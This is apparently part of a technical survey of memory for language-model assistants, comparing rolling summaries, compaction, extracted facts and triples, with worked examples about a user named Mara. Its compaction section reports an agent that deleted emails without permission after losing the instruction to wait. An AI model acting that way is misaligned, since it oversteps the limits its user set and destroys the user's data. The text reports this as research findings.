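A language model writes a summary to use in place of a longer text. A summary of a few hundred words can draw on every message in a long history but has to leave out most of the detail, whereas a chunk store gives the reader only a few passages. Developers use the word "summary" for four forms of memory.

| Kind | What the model reads to write it | What happens to the older text | How it reaches the reader |
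|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling summary | The last summary and the turns since then | The new summary replaces it | Always in the prompt |
| Session summary | One session | It can stay in the store | By search |
| Tree of summaries | Several lower-level summaries | The lower levels stay | By search, or with the top level always in the prompt |
| General conclusion | Events from many sessions | The events stay | By search |

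### Rolling summaries and compaction

RecurrentGPT, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a rolling summary to write long stories. At each step, the model received the latest paragraph, a plan for the next one and a short-term memory of 10 to 20 sentences. After writing the new paragraph, the model updated this memory by removing sentences that were no longer necessary and adding new developments. The system also stored earlier content outside the prompt and searched it with embeddings.

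In a chat, the update step looks like this:

```
summary = ""
turns = []                     # recent turns, word for word

for each new turn:
    add the turn to turns
    if length(summary + turns) > limit:
        old   = all of turns except the last k
        turns = the last k turns
        summary = model("Summarise for later use", summary + old)
    prompt = summary + turns
```

Each new summary draws partly on the previous one, so a detail from the first week remains only if every later rewrite keeps it.

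Today's coding agents usually compact a conversation by replacing older turns with a summary written by the model, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes for Claude. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word and compact again when the conversation grows. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction* page, automatic compaction starts at 150,000 input tokens by default. The default prompt asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, including the current state, the next steps and what it has learned. The service then drops everything before the summary, so the next summary has to build on the last one.

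Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users tell it what the summary should focus on. After compaction, it also restores some original text by rereading up to five of the files it has used, choosing the most recently modified, according to Anthropic. For a file over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. Rereading works for code because the files are still on disk. An assistant talking to Mara can't do this unless the application has saved the transcript.

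Cline, another coding agent, used to truncate old messages and now replaces them with a summary. Evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute can warn a model to save important content to a separate memory before compaction. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret. It is a borderline case of token-level memory because developers cannot check what the item contains.

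### Summaries of sessions, days and pages

MemoryBank (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gave a companion chatbot two levels of summaries. A model summarised each day's events, then summarised the daily summaries into an overall account. It did the same for the user's personality.

```
at the end of day d:
    daily[d] = model("Summarise the events", conversations of day d)
    overall  = model("Summarise", all daily summaries)
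```

MemoryBank leaves each daily summary unchanged, so only two rounds of summarizing separate the overall summary from the original words, however long the history becomes. It also keeps the conversations and searches both their turns and the event summaries.

Its rule for forgetting came from research on human memory. An item's retention is R = e^(−t/S), where t is the time since the system stored or last recalled the item and S is the item's strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall. If t counts days, an item never recalled falls to R = 0.14 after two days and 0.001 after a week. This may suit small talk, but it would be dangerous for Mara's test result, which matters even if nobody mentions it for months.

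ReadAgent (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used summaries mainly as keys for finding the original text. A model divided a long document into pages at natural breaks and wrote a short gist of each one. To answer a question, it read all the gists, chose which pages to look up and read those in full. This let the model work with texts up to about 20 times longer than its context window.

*TA-Mem* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original dialogue in its records. Its model divides a conversation by topic and writes a summary, keywords, facts and dated events for each segment. Keeping the dialogue makes errors in the extracted text less likely to mislead the reader.

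### Conclusions drawn from many events

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues simulated a town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. Every character had a dated list of observations, and a model rated the importance of each one from 1 to 10. When the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day, the character produced what the paper calls reflections:

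```
if total importance of recent events > 150:
    questions = model("Which 3 questions could these answer?", latest 100 records)
    for each question:
        evidence = search(store, question)
        insights = model("What can you infer?", evidence)
        add each insight to the store, with links to its evidence
```

A reflection could become evidence for later reflections, so the conclusions could form a tree of their own. The links provide provenance.

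The word "reflection" has a narrower meaning in some later work. Luo and colleagues use it for correcting or refining the record of a single episode, and call general rules drawn from many similar episodes "experience".

### Mara's conversation in summary

Suppose that a model writes one sentence about each of Mara's four sessions:

- 3 March: Mara thinks she may have a peanut allergy.
- 10 March: Mara took an allergy test, which was negative for peanuts and positive for cashews.
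- 2 April: Mara moved from Leeds to Porto.
- 9 May: Mara had a second appointment and doesn't want cashew suggestions.

A rolling summary that must also fit a year of other subjects might contain only this: "Mara lives in Porto. She is allergic to cashews but not peanuts, and doesn't want cashew suggestions." A general conclusion might be that Mara is careful about what she eats.

| Question | From the session summaries | From the rolling summary |
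|---|---|---|
| What exactly did she say about suggesting cashews? | Lost, including the exception | Lost, including the exception |
| How much has she spent in total? | Lost | Lost |
| Where does she live now? | Porto | Porto |
| Is she allergic to peanuts? | No, the test was negative | No |
| Why was she tested? | She suspected a peanut allergy | Lost |

The general conclusion doesn't contain the answer to any of the five questions. A better model could have kept the prices, since a summary of four short sessions has room for them. But a real history would contain hundreds of such details, and the model would have to choose which to keep before Mara asked about any of them.

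The missing exception could also change the assistant's behavior. If Mara asks for a dinner-party menu, an assistant using either set of summaries would avoid cashews, although she explicitly allowed them when she cooks for others.

### The data processing inequality

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* expresses the loss formally. Let X be the original history, Z the summary and A the answer to a future question. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about A, in bits. If the model writes Z using only X, the data processing inequality states that

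I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

The proof takes two steps. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to write the information in X and Z together:

I(A; X, Z) = I(A; X) + I(A; Z | X) = I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z)

Once the transcript X is known, the summary Z adds no information about the answer A, so I(A; Z | X) = 0. The loss, which is the information about the answer that is in the transcript but not in the summary, is therefore I(A; X) − I(A; Z) = I(A; X | Z). It cannot be negative.

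Suppose eight totals for Mara's spending are equally likely before the reader sees anything. The reader's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the transcript removes all of it. If the summary always narrows the eight totals to four, it provides 1 bit and loses the other 2. No later model can recover those 2 bits from the summary alone.

The inequality allows the loss to be small or even zero. For example, a summary that names Porto keeps everything needed to answer "Where does Mara live now?" The inequality also applies to every other form that a model derives from the conversation, including the database records that the paper recommends. It is therefore a reason to keep the original conversation, but not by itself a reason to prefer records to summaries.

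Mutual information also doesn't predict how well a real reader will do, because it assumes a reader that can use everything in the text. A language model with limited attention may answer better from a short text that contains less information. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used dialogues whose questions never became harder. Over turns 21 to 100, three models answered 10% to 14% of the questions correctly with the dialogue history, but 82% to 86% with a verified summary of the current state. Because the summaries were verified, the result doesn't show how often a model will write a correct one.

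### Losses in a single compaction

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that limit how an assistant may carry out a task. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13.

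In their larger test, Wang and colleagues placed an instruction at the start of contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods kept 17% of such instructions on average. Results varied widely, even for a single model. With GPT-5.4-mini, tested on contexts of 220,000 tokens, retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the type of conversation. On one set of agent tasks, retention reached about 90% with inputs of 10,000 tokens, then declined as the inputs grew, although the summaries stayed roughly the same length. Adding a separate list of instructions to the prompt after each compaction raised retention above 90% in all three main scenarios.

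Cai and colleagues found a similar effect of length in MemU's summaries. They joined LongMemEval sessions to make MemU process more text at once. MemU then stored less, answered less accurately, and more often missed one of two pieces of evidence that a question required. If Mara mentioned both payments in one very long session, the summary might keep only one.

Summaries are especially likely to lose specific figures. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 invented drug measurements by a factor of 36.7, to about 3,000 characters. From the summary, the model then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and replied that it lacked the information for the other 12. The 40% score is unlikely to hold for all 2,000 facts, because 800 of them would have to fit into fewer than four characters each. It is more encouraging that the model gave no wrong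 answers, since a model that reports missing information can search the transcript if the application has kept it.

### Repeated rewriting

Even a small loss per rewrite adds up. If a detail survives each rewrite with probability p, and the losses are independent, it survives n rewrites with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, its chance of surviving falls below half after 14 rewrites and to 36% after 20. Mara's total needs two payments, and the chance that both would survive 20 rewrites is only 13%. A detail in MemoryBank's overall account has gone through only two rewrites, which would give it a 90% chance at the same p, although p may well be lower when one short account has to cover a whole year.

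Losses are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that has kept a prominent fact once will probably keep it again, so real survival may be higher than pⁿ. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code's compaction command to compact the instruction files of 20 coding agents. After one round, 53% of the safety rules in the files remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained. If losses had been independent and continued at the first round's rate, 4% would have remained (0.53⁵).

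Compression contributed to that fall along with repetition. Each round aimed to halve the text, which would leave about 3% after five rounds if the targets compound. In the single-round comparison, the team also cut each output to its token budget before scoring, so any rule past the cut counted as lost. The two causes are also hard to separate in Zahn and Chana's experiment, which placed 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation. The summaries kept 91% of the decisions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three, while total compression rose from 9 to 17 and then 31 times.

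Zerhoudi and colleagues avoided most of the loss by labelling each item first and leaving rules and procedures unchanged. This kept 96% of the rules over five rounds. Labelling is less reliable in conversations, where people often state a risk as a plain fact. GPT-5.4-mini recognised safety rules phrased this way, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", only 62% of the time. Asking the model whether removing the item could make some action unsafe raised this to 90%.

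Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of compressing once from that of compressing repeatedly. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each sequence consisted of eight attempts at one game, each from a different starting position and scored from 0 to 5. Liu compared four ways of passing on what earlier attempts had revealed. The scores below are GPT-6.1 Sol's averages over the last four attempts, on the ten games where passing on notes lowered its scores most.

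| What the player receives | What the writer of the note reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note of at most 300 characters | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of at most 300 characters | The full record of all attempts so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own complete history, as a single continuing player | No note | 4.24 |

The first two rows have the same length limit, so the difference of 1.82 points, 70% of the total loss, comes from writing each note from the previous one. Compressing the full record once lowered the score by another 0.82 points, and changing the player did not lower it. Repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the games with the largest losses probably exaggerates the effect. Across all 56 games, writing from the full record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score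 from 3.77 to 4.16, out of a possible gain of 0.64.

Better instructions made little difference. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas gave a score of 1.57, slightly below the 1.65 from the plain request. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters gave a score of 3.83, perhaps because longer notes left room for observations the writer did not yet understand.

Liu also checked the notes fact by fact. A correct statement in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Missing facts were a bigger problem, because a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time. Discovering a rule over several attempts depends on observations that look unimportant individually, and each writer had discarded them. Mara's remarks are easier to understand than hidden rules, but a €40 payment may look just as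 unimportant until someone asks for the total.

Rewriting a summary can also change the meaning of the details it keeps. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the gradual shift towards a generic account "summarization drift". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference could grow stronger with each rewrite until the assistant acts against the user's real wishes. Mara's instruction could turn into "never suggest cashews", and then into "Mara avoids nuts". The paper proposes measuring drift as the distance between the embeddings of the current memory and a correct record. This measure might miss the change that matters most to Mara, the loss of her exception, because her instruction could have nearly the same embedding without it.

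The most direct remedy is to keep the transcript and write every new summary from it. This takes more computation. With a rolling summary, the model reads each of 20 equal-length sessions once. If it instead rewrites the summary from the full transcript after every session, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 sessions' worth of text. The transcript must also fit into the model's context window.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summaries of summaries with less compute. Each compaction summarizes only the work since the previous one and discards the older summary. This suits a coding agent, whose recent actions often reflect what it learned earlier. But Mara's assistant could lose her test result if two compactions passed without anyone mentioning it.

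### Themes, moods and the course of events

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. "How has Mara felt about moving to Porto?" may depend on fifty messages about neighbours, trains and phone calls home, few of which resemble the question. A search for 15 chunks would return only a sample, perhaps favouring messages that name the city. A summary of the whole period can show that she complained less each month. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* accepts that searching text remains useful for recalling themes and broad context.

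Summaries can also make connections between events explicit. A sentence such as "Mara took an allergy test because she suspected peanuts" joins a reason and an event from two sessions, so a single search can find both.

General conclusions help when a question is about a person's character or tastes. In *Generative Agents*, the character Maria had talked with her friend Wolfgang many times, but without her reflections she could not say what he might like for his birthday. With them, she suggested something related to composing music with mathematics. Removing reflections also lowered human judges' ratings of the characters' believability from 29.89 to 26.88, on a scale derived from pairwise rankings. The profile-keeping systems that beat RAW-RAG on PersonaMem-v2 may have had a similar advantage.

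But a conclusion can go further than its evidence. If Mara cooks three meatless dinners for visiting friends, a model might infer that she is vegetarian and leave meat out of every later suggestion. If the conclusion links to her messages about those dinners, the model can check it against what she said.

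## Extracted facts and what they save

An extracted fact is a short sentence that a model extracts from a conversation and that makes sense on its own, such as "Mara's allergy test on 10 March was negative for peanuts". A summary of that conversation would combine the result with everything else Mara discussed, and a single embedding might have to represent all of it. Because a fact makes one claim, a search can find it separately, and a program can replace it without rewriting other facts. A fact is also less rigid than a subject-relation-object triple, because a sentence can include a date, a reason or an exception.

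*SGMem* (2025) instructs its extraction model to write each fact as a self-contained sentence, avoid pronouns, keep every available detail of time, place and quantity, and add nothing beyond the text. The errors that matter most for Mara break the last two rules.

### How Mem0 extracts facts

In the version of the system that *Mem0* describes, extraction runs on each new exchange:

1. The system takes the two newest messages, usually one from the user and the assistant's reply.
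2. It adds the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation, which a separate process refreshes periodically.
3. A language model (GPT-4o mini in the paper's experiments) reads all of this and lists the facts in the two newest messages.
4. An embedding model turns each fact into a vector. The system compares the fact with the ten most similar stored facts, then adds it, changes or deletes an old fact, or does nothing.

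The older messages help the model resolve references. If Mara writes "it came back negative", the model can use them to write "Mara's peanut allergy test came back negative". Under the stricter rules in *Memory-R2* (2026), every fact must name the speaker, and the model must discard a fact if the current turn doesn't show who or what it is about.

Mem0's original prompt, which *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces in part, instructs the model to extract preferences, plans, health information such as dietary restrictions, and personal details such as names and important dates. *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) lists further categories, including travel preferences and favourite films. None of these covers what Mara pays for things. *Memory-R2* instructs its model not to infer or store diagnoses, a rule that might also exclude her test result.

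In the original Mem0, facts carry timestamps, and the reader model works out relative dates when it answers. If a memory from 4 May 2022 mentions a trip to India "last year", the model has to conclude that the trip was in 2021. This works only if the timestamp records when the user spoke, not when the system processed the message.

Until April 2026, Mem0 used one model call to extract facts and another to reconcile them with the store. According to its upgrade guide, it now uses a single call that only adds facts. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that the system now also stores what the assistant said, such as a recommendation or a booking, which the old version often ignored. A May 2026 review of the open-source code, also titled *Mem0*, found that the prompt now tells the model to convert relative dates using the date of the conversation. The review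 also found that the default records link each fact only weakly to its source, without showing which words in the conversation it came from.

The new facts are also longer. MemoryPlugin's *Smart Extraction*, a guide from the maker of another memory product, reports a budget of roughly 15 to 80 words per fact. Its prompt suggests 5 to 15 facts for ten or more messages. The prompt is also meant to stop the model from extracting the first topic of a long message thoroughly and neglecting the rest.

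### Mara's conversation as facts

| What Mara said | A careful extraction | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| She may be allergic to peanuts | On 3 March, Mara suspected that she was allergic to peanuts | Mara is allergic to peanuts |
| She paid €40 for a test, with the results | Mara paid €40 for an allergy test on 10 March. The test was negative for peanuts and positive for cashews | The results without the price |
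| She moved but is keeping her flat | Mara moved from Leeds to Porto on 2 April. She is keeping her Leeds flat until June | Mara has a flat in Leeds |
| She paid €25 for a second appointment | Mara paid €25 for a second appointment on 9 May | Mara had a second appointment |
| "never suggest cashews unless I'm cooking for others" | Mara doesn't want cashew suggestions unless she is cooking for others | Mara doesn't want cashew suggestions |

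The carefully extracted facts answer four of the five questions, and they preserve the meaning of the cashew instruction but not its exact words. From the facts with errors, the reader cannot calculate the total or mention the exception. It also has to choose between a plain statement that Mara is allergic to peanuts and a test result that contradicts it.

Uncertainty seems especially easy to lose. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, on ten invented cases in which someone mentioned in passing that a colleague named Alice was now an administrator. Both products stored this as an established fact every time, while a store of the original messages never did. The test used hearsay and a single extraction model, so the rate may be lower for a remark like Mara's "may be allergic" or with a stronger model.

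Kwon also showed that the wording affects later decisions. Five models wrongly granted 81% of access requests when the prompt falsely stated that Alice was an administrator, but between 0% and 40% when it stated that she was "probably" one. An assistant that reads "Mara is allergic to peanuts" may therefore act with more confidence than her remark justified. Better instructions could help. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses a version of Mem0's newer prompt with instructions to preserve qualifiers and not to infer unsupported attributes.

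*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for lost conditions like Mara's exception. In one example, Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and the question is whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" would wrongly answer yes. The test has 100 questions with the rule in a single sentence, like Mara's instruction, and 100 with the rule spread over three separate sentences. Garg and colleagues found that, across four memory systems, longer memories helped on tasks that depend on preserving details but hurt on tasks that depend on search. Using a stronger language model made little difference.

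When an answer is wrong, a developer can check the store to find out why. *MemTrace* (2026) counts a failure as an extraction error only if the critical information never entered the store. If the store contains Mara's €40 payment but the search misses it, that is a retrieval error, and a better extraction prompt would not fix it.

### EMem's near-verbatim facts

Facts can be detailed enough to keep much of the conversation. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Zhou and Han, 2025) introduced EMem, a system that stores events. Its model might combine several messages about a trip into one sentence saying that Bob spent five days in Tokyo in March 2024 to attend a named AI symposium at Tokyo University. For Mara, one event could include the test, its date, price and both results, so a search for any of these would return them all.

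EMem also records the turns each event came from. For long assistant replies, it can store a block of several sentences, with a short summary as the key and the whole block as the value.

With GPT-4o mini as the extractor, EMem produced about 861 items per LongMemEval-S history. Their average lengths imply a total of about 41,000 words, roughly half of the original 78,000. The reader receives only a small part of this, because EMem fetches the 30 closest items and a language model removes the irrelevant ones. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, the reader received about 740 tokens on average, fewer than the 1,764 that *Mem0* reports for its own shorter facts.

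| Benchmark and reader | Mem0 | EMem | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o mini | 61.3% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1 mini | 66.3% | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4o mini | no result | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1 mini | no result | 83.0% | 65.6% |

Zhou and Han copied the other systems' LoCoMo scores from an earlier paper. EMem's filter also contributed to its lead, but only a small part of it. Without the filter, EMem with GPT-4o mini scored 74.8% on LoCoMo, still more than 13 points above Mem0, and 72.4% on LongMemEval.

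EMem did worst on questions about a user's preferences. With GPT-4.1 mini, it answered 46.7% of them correctly, while Nemori, which also writes narrative episodes, answered 86.7%. Zhou and Han explain that their extractor looks for events and can drop attitudes and style. If Mara mentioned a restaurant enthusiastically, EMem might record the visit but not her enthusiasm. Even near-verbatim facts leave something out, which is consistent with Bao and colleagues' finding that EMem's store gave weaker results than raw text.

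### Lost details, scattered evidence and uneven extraction

In *Rethinking How to Remember*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined extracted facts separately as an index and as evidence. A system that used the facts as an index found more of the relevant evidence than one that searched the original dialogue. Searching the dialogue for "career" returned many sentences that merely contained "job" or "career", while a fact already combined the relevant information from several turns.

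Sun and colleagues found that extracted facts were worse evidence than the original dialogue. They counted how many words of the reference answers appeared in each store, and the facts lost 14.5% more than the dialogue. In one case, the extractor had dropped the word "trans", which the answer depended on. This measure counts a correct paraphrase as a loss, so it may overstate how much information the facts lost.

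Sun and colleagues also found that answers were much less accurate when a question required several facts, even if the search had found them all. They call this shallow reasoning and attribute it to the facts being isolated from one another. This isolation is probably only part of the cause, since GPT-4o mini also struggled to combine evidence when Bao and colleagues gave it the original sessions.

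The third problem was uneven extraction. Results from a fixed prompt varied considerably between conversations because people express the same thing in different ways. Some speakers named the Pomodoro technique, while others described working for 25 minutes and resting for 5. The extractor didn't recognise the description as the same technique, so a search for the name could miss it.

TriMem, a system by Sun and colleagues, links each fact to the original dialogue and adds a profile of each person. It also revises the extraction prompt by having a stronger model analyse wrong answers and suggest changes. They did this for four rounds on two LoCoMo conversations, then used the resulting prompt on the remaining conversations and other benchmarks.

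### Accuracy compared with full context

A model that uses extracted facts reads much less text than one that uses the full conversation. In *Mem0*'s LoCoMo experiments, the median time to search and answer was 0.71 seconds with facts and 9.87 seconds with the full conversation, but accuracy was lower with facts, at 66.88% compared with 72.90%.

In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) found a much larger difference in accuracy with newer models. They used Mem0's open-source software, with GPT-5 nano extracting the facts and GPT-5 mini answering from the 20 facts closest to the question. For comparison, they gave the full history to GPT-5 mini and to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-5 mini judged each answer three times, and they used the majority verdict.

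| Benchmark | Histories | Average tokens | Questions | Facts, GPT-5 mini | Full context, GPT-5 mini | Full context, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 500 | 101,601 | 500 | 49.00% | 82.40% | 48.20% |
| LoCoMo | 10 | 15,966 | 1,986 | 57.68% | 92.85% | 81.69% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 222 | 22,997 | 589 | 62.48% | 69.75% | 60.50% |

With GPT-5 mini, extracted facts scored 33.4 points lower than the whole history on LongMemEval and 35.2 points lower on LoCoMo, but only 7.3 points lower on PersonaMem-v2, which asks about a user's stable traits and habits. Extraction suits such traits because one sentence can often state a trait completely. On LongMemEval, GPT-OSS-120B with the whole history did no better than the extracted facts, so a weaker model may gain little from having the whole history.

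On LongMemEval, extraction reduced each history to about 2,909 tokens, a ratio of 35 to 1. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit give three examples of what went missing:

- The store recorded that a user liked art-themed day trips but not the dates of two museum visits. Asked how many days apart they were, the reader answered 0 instead of 7.
- It recorded that another user had managed interns at a startup, but not the job title, marketing specialist.
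- It recorded yoga twice a week and missed a later change to three times.

Some of the loss came from the setup. The instructions told the model to ignore the assistant's messages, although LongMemEval has questions about what the assistant said. They also emphasised identity, family planning and mental health, topics that cover few of the incidental details LongMemEval asks about. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, and it ran at a low reasoning setting.

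Mem0's results for its redesigned system suggest that a better setup can recover much of the loss. Its paid platform scored 94.4% on LongMemEval and 92.5% on LoCoMo, compared with 67.8% and 71.4% for the old version. On LongMemEval questions about the assistant's own statements, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 98.2%. Mem0 reported these figures itself, and its setup differs from the one in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's study in more than extraction. The results show that a 33-point loss is not inherent to storing facts, but they don't establish that facts now match full context.

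Very long histories remain difficult. On BEAM, the redesigned Mem0 scored 64.1% with histories of 1 million tokens and 48.6% with 10 million. At the longer length, it still scored 90.4% on following preferences, but only 20.2% on the order of events and 16.3% on reasoning about time. Mem0's developers acknowledge that matching individual facts and entities is not enough for such questions.

### The break-even point

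A store of facts has a one-off writing cost, W, and a small reading cost, r, for each question. Full context has no writing cost, but the first question costs F, the price of reading the whole history. With prompt caching, each later question costs a smaller amount, c. After N questions, the totals are

facts: W + N × r

full context: F + (N − 1) × c

Facts are cheaper when W + N × r < F + (N − 1) × c. Collecting the terms with N gives N × (c − r) > W − F + c. If a cached reading of the history costs more than a reading of the facts, so that c > r, then facts become cheaper when

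N > (W − F + c) / (c − r)

Without caching, every question costs F, so c = F and the condition becomes N > W / (F − r).

For an average LongMemEval history, the totals that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit report imply W = $0.0437, r = $0.0013, F = $0.0265 and c = $0.0036. The formula gives (0.0437 − 0.0265 + 0.0036) / (0.0036 − 0.0013), or just over 9, so facts become cheaper at the tenth question. After 20 questions, facts have cost $0.0700 and full context $0.0947, a saving of 26%. Without caching, the result is 1.7, so facts become cheaper at the second question.

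| Length of history | Writing cost | First question, full context | Later questions, full context, cached | Facts become cheaper at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens | $0.0129 | $0.0086 | $0.0018 | question 13 |
| 100,000 tokens | $0.0430 | $0.0261 | $0.0036 | question 10 |
| 200,000 tokens | $0.0859 | $0.0511 | $0.0061 | question 9 |
| 500,000 tokens | $0.2148 | $0.1261 | $0.0136 | question 9 |

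The break-even point hardly changes for histories longer than 200,000 tokens because W, F and c all grow roughly in proportion to the history. In a short history, c may be no larger than r. At the study's 90% caching discount, rereading about 10,500 cached tokens costs as much as reading 1,046 tokens of newly retrieved facts, the average in the study. With a history shorter than 10,500 tokens, using extracted facts would never recover the cost of writing them.

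The break-even point also depends on how much text is retrieved. Mem0's redesigned system gives the reader 6,787 tokens per LongMemEval question. Retrieving that amount, with everything else in the study unchanged, would move the break-even point for an average history from question 10 to question 25.

Prices in late 2026 can change the result entirely. At Claude Fable 5.2's rates ($8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for cache reads), F is $0.81 and c is $0.02 for the average LongMemEval history. The table below assumes both methods produce answers of equal length, so answer costs cancel out. The GPT-5 nano rows keep the study's writing cost. Extraction in the study used about 245,000 input tokens per history, more than twice the history's length. Those tokens would cost $1.96 with Fable 5.2, before any output.

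| Extraction model | Tokens of facts per question | When facts are cheaper, without caching | When facts are cheaper, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1,046 | From question 1 | From question 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 6,787 | From question 1 | Only up to question 22 |
| Fable 5.2 | 1,046 | From question 3 at the earliest | From question 98 at the earliest |
| Fable 5.2 | 6,787 | From question 3 at the earliest | Never |

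In the second row, using extracted facts is cheaper at first because the first reading of the full history is expensive. After that, 6,787 new tokens cost $0.054, while 101,601 cached ones cost $0.020, so full context eventually becomes cheaper overall. Anthropic's extra charge for writing to the cache would delay this somewhat.

The caching column applies only if each question arrives before the cache expires. None of these calculations include the developer's cost of extracting facts from each new session.

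Extracted facts can also be compared with RAW-RAG, which has no extraction cost. Without the expansion to complete turns, RAW-RAG gave the reader 4,144 tokens per LongMemEval question. Using 1,046 tokens of facts instead saves 3,098 tokens per question, or about $0.0008 at the study's price for GPT-5 mini. Leaving aside the cost of running RAW-RAG's reranker, these savings would not cover the cost of writing the facts until question 57. With Fable 5.2 as the reader and GPT-5 nano as the extractor, they would cover it at question 2. The redesigned Mem0 would never recover its writing cost, because it gives the reader more text than RAW-RAG does.

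## Triples and knowledge graphs

A triple is a fact in three parts, (subject, relation, object), such as (Mara, lives in, Porto). A sentence can hold more information, but a program can look up each part of a triple separately. To find out where Mara lives, it searches for triples with the subject "Mara" and the relation "lives in", then reads off the object. It can also search by relation and object to list everyone who lives in Porto. Triples that share a subject or an object connect to one another, and together they form a knowledge graph.

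### Writing and reading triples with text commands

Modarressi, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *RET-LLM*, trained a language model to manage its own store of triples, a table with three columns. When the user states a fact, the model generates a write command. When the user asks a question, it generates a read command with one or two of the three parts filled in:

```
MEM_WRITE{Mara » lives in » Porto}
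MEM_READ{Mara » lives in » }
```

A separate program, the controller, scans the model's output for these commands. When it finds a read command, it pauses the model, searches the table and adds every matching triple to the text. The model then writes its answer, and the user doesn't see the commands or the added triples. The search looks for the exact wording of each part and compares embeddings only if that wording isn't in the table.

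The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on text about invented people, each with one of five relations to a company, such as founder or customer. The paper gives a few examples of correct answers but no scores, so it shows only that the commands can work on simple statements.

*MemLLM* (Modarressi, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further and measured the results, using two fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B, another small open model. The writing model goes through a text one sentence at a time and lists the triples in each. It can also see the earlier sentences, so it can tell who "she" refers to. The reading model can search the store mid-sentence, just before it needs a name.

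The training data came mainly from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which people have marked entities and 96 types of relation. For the writing model, the correct output was the list of marked triples, which could be empty. For the reading model, the team inserted queries immediately before entities that had a marked relation to something earlier in the text. They also used over 100,000 automatically labelled documents, after using a language model to remove labels that the text didn't support.

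MemLLM requires a query to name the relation and one entity. If the query contains the subject s and the relation r, a stored triple with the subject s′ and the relation r′ matches when

½ × (cos(s, s′) + cos(r, r′)) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. Each of the two similarities must also pass a threshold of its own. The system embeds each distinct entity and relation only once. Its store of 111 million triples from Wikipedia needed about 21 million embeddings, while storing every triple as a sentence would have required 111 million.

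The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had to choose between three equally likely ones. The Wikipedia triples lowered perplexity from 3.510 to 2.986 on names that a search of the store might supply. Perplexity fell to 2.596 when the team replaced them with the human-marked triples for the test documents. Supplying the ideal queries at the ideal points lowered it to 1.364, so searching at the wrong moment or for the wrong thing had raised the model's perplexity considerably.

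In another test, the team gave MemLLM 1,000 corrected facts, such as a person's birthplace, one after another. It answered 78% of the original questions and 76% of reworded ones in line with the corrections, and 97% of its answers to unrelated questions were unaffected. It averaged higher across these three measures than three rival methods did. Of 216 wrong answers, 45 occurred because the writing model had not stored the correction, 95 because the search didn't find it, and 63 because the model had the correction but didn't use it. Neither paper tested conversations, which are harder to turn into triples than statements about companies and birthplaces.

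### Mara's conversation in triples

| Date | Triples | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | (Mara, allergic to, peanuts) | That it was only a suspicion |
| 10 March | (Mara, took, allergy test); (allergy test, cost, €40); (allergy test, negative for, peanuts); (allergy test, positive for, cashews) | The reason for the test |
| 2 April | (Mara, lives in, Porto); (Mara, keeps a flat in, Leeds) | That she is giving up the flat in June |
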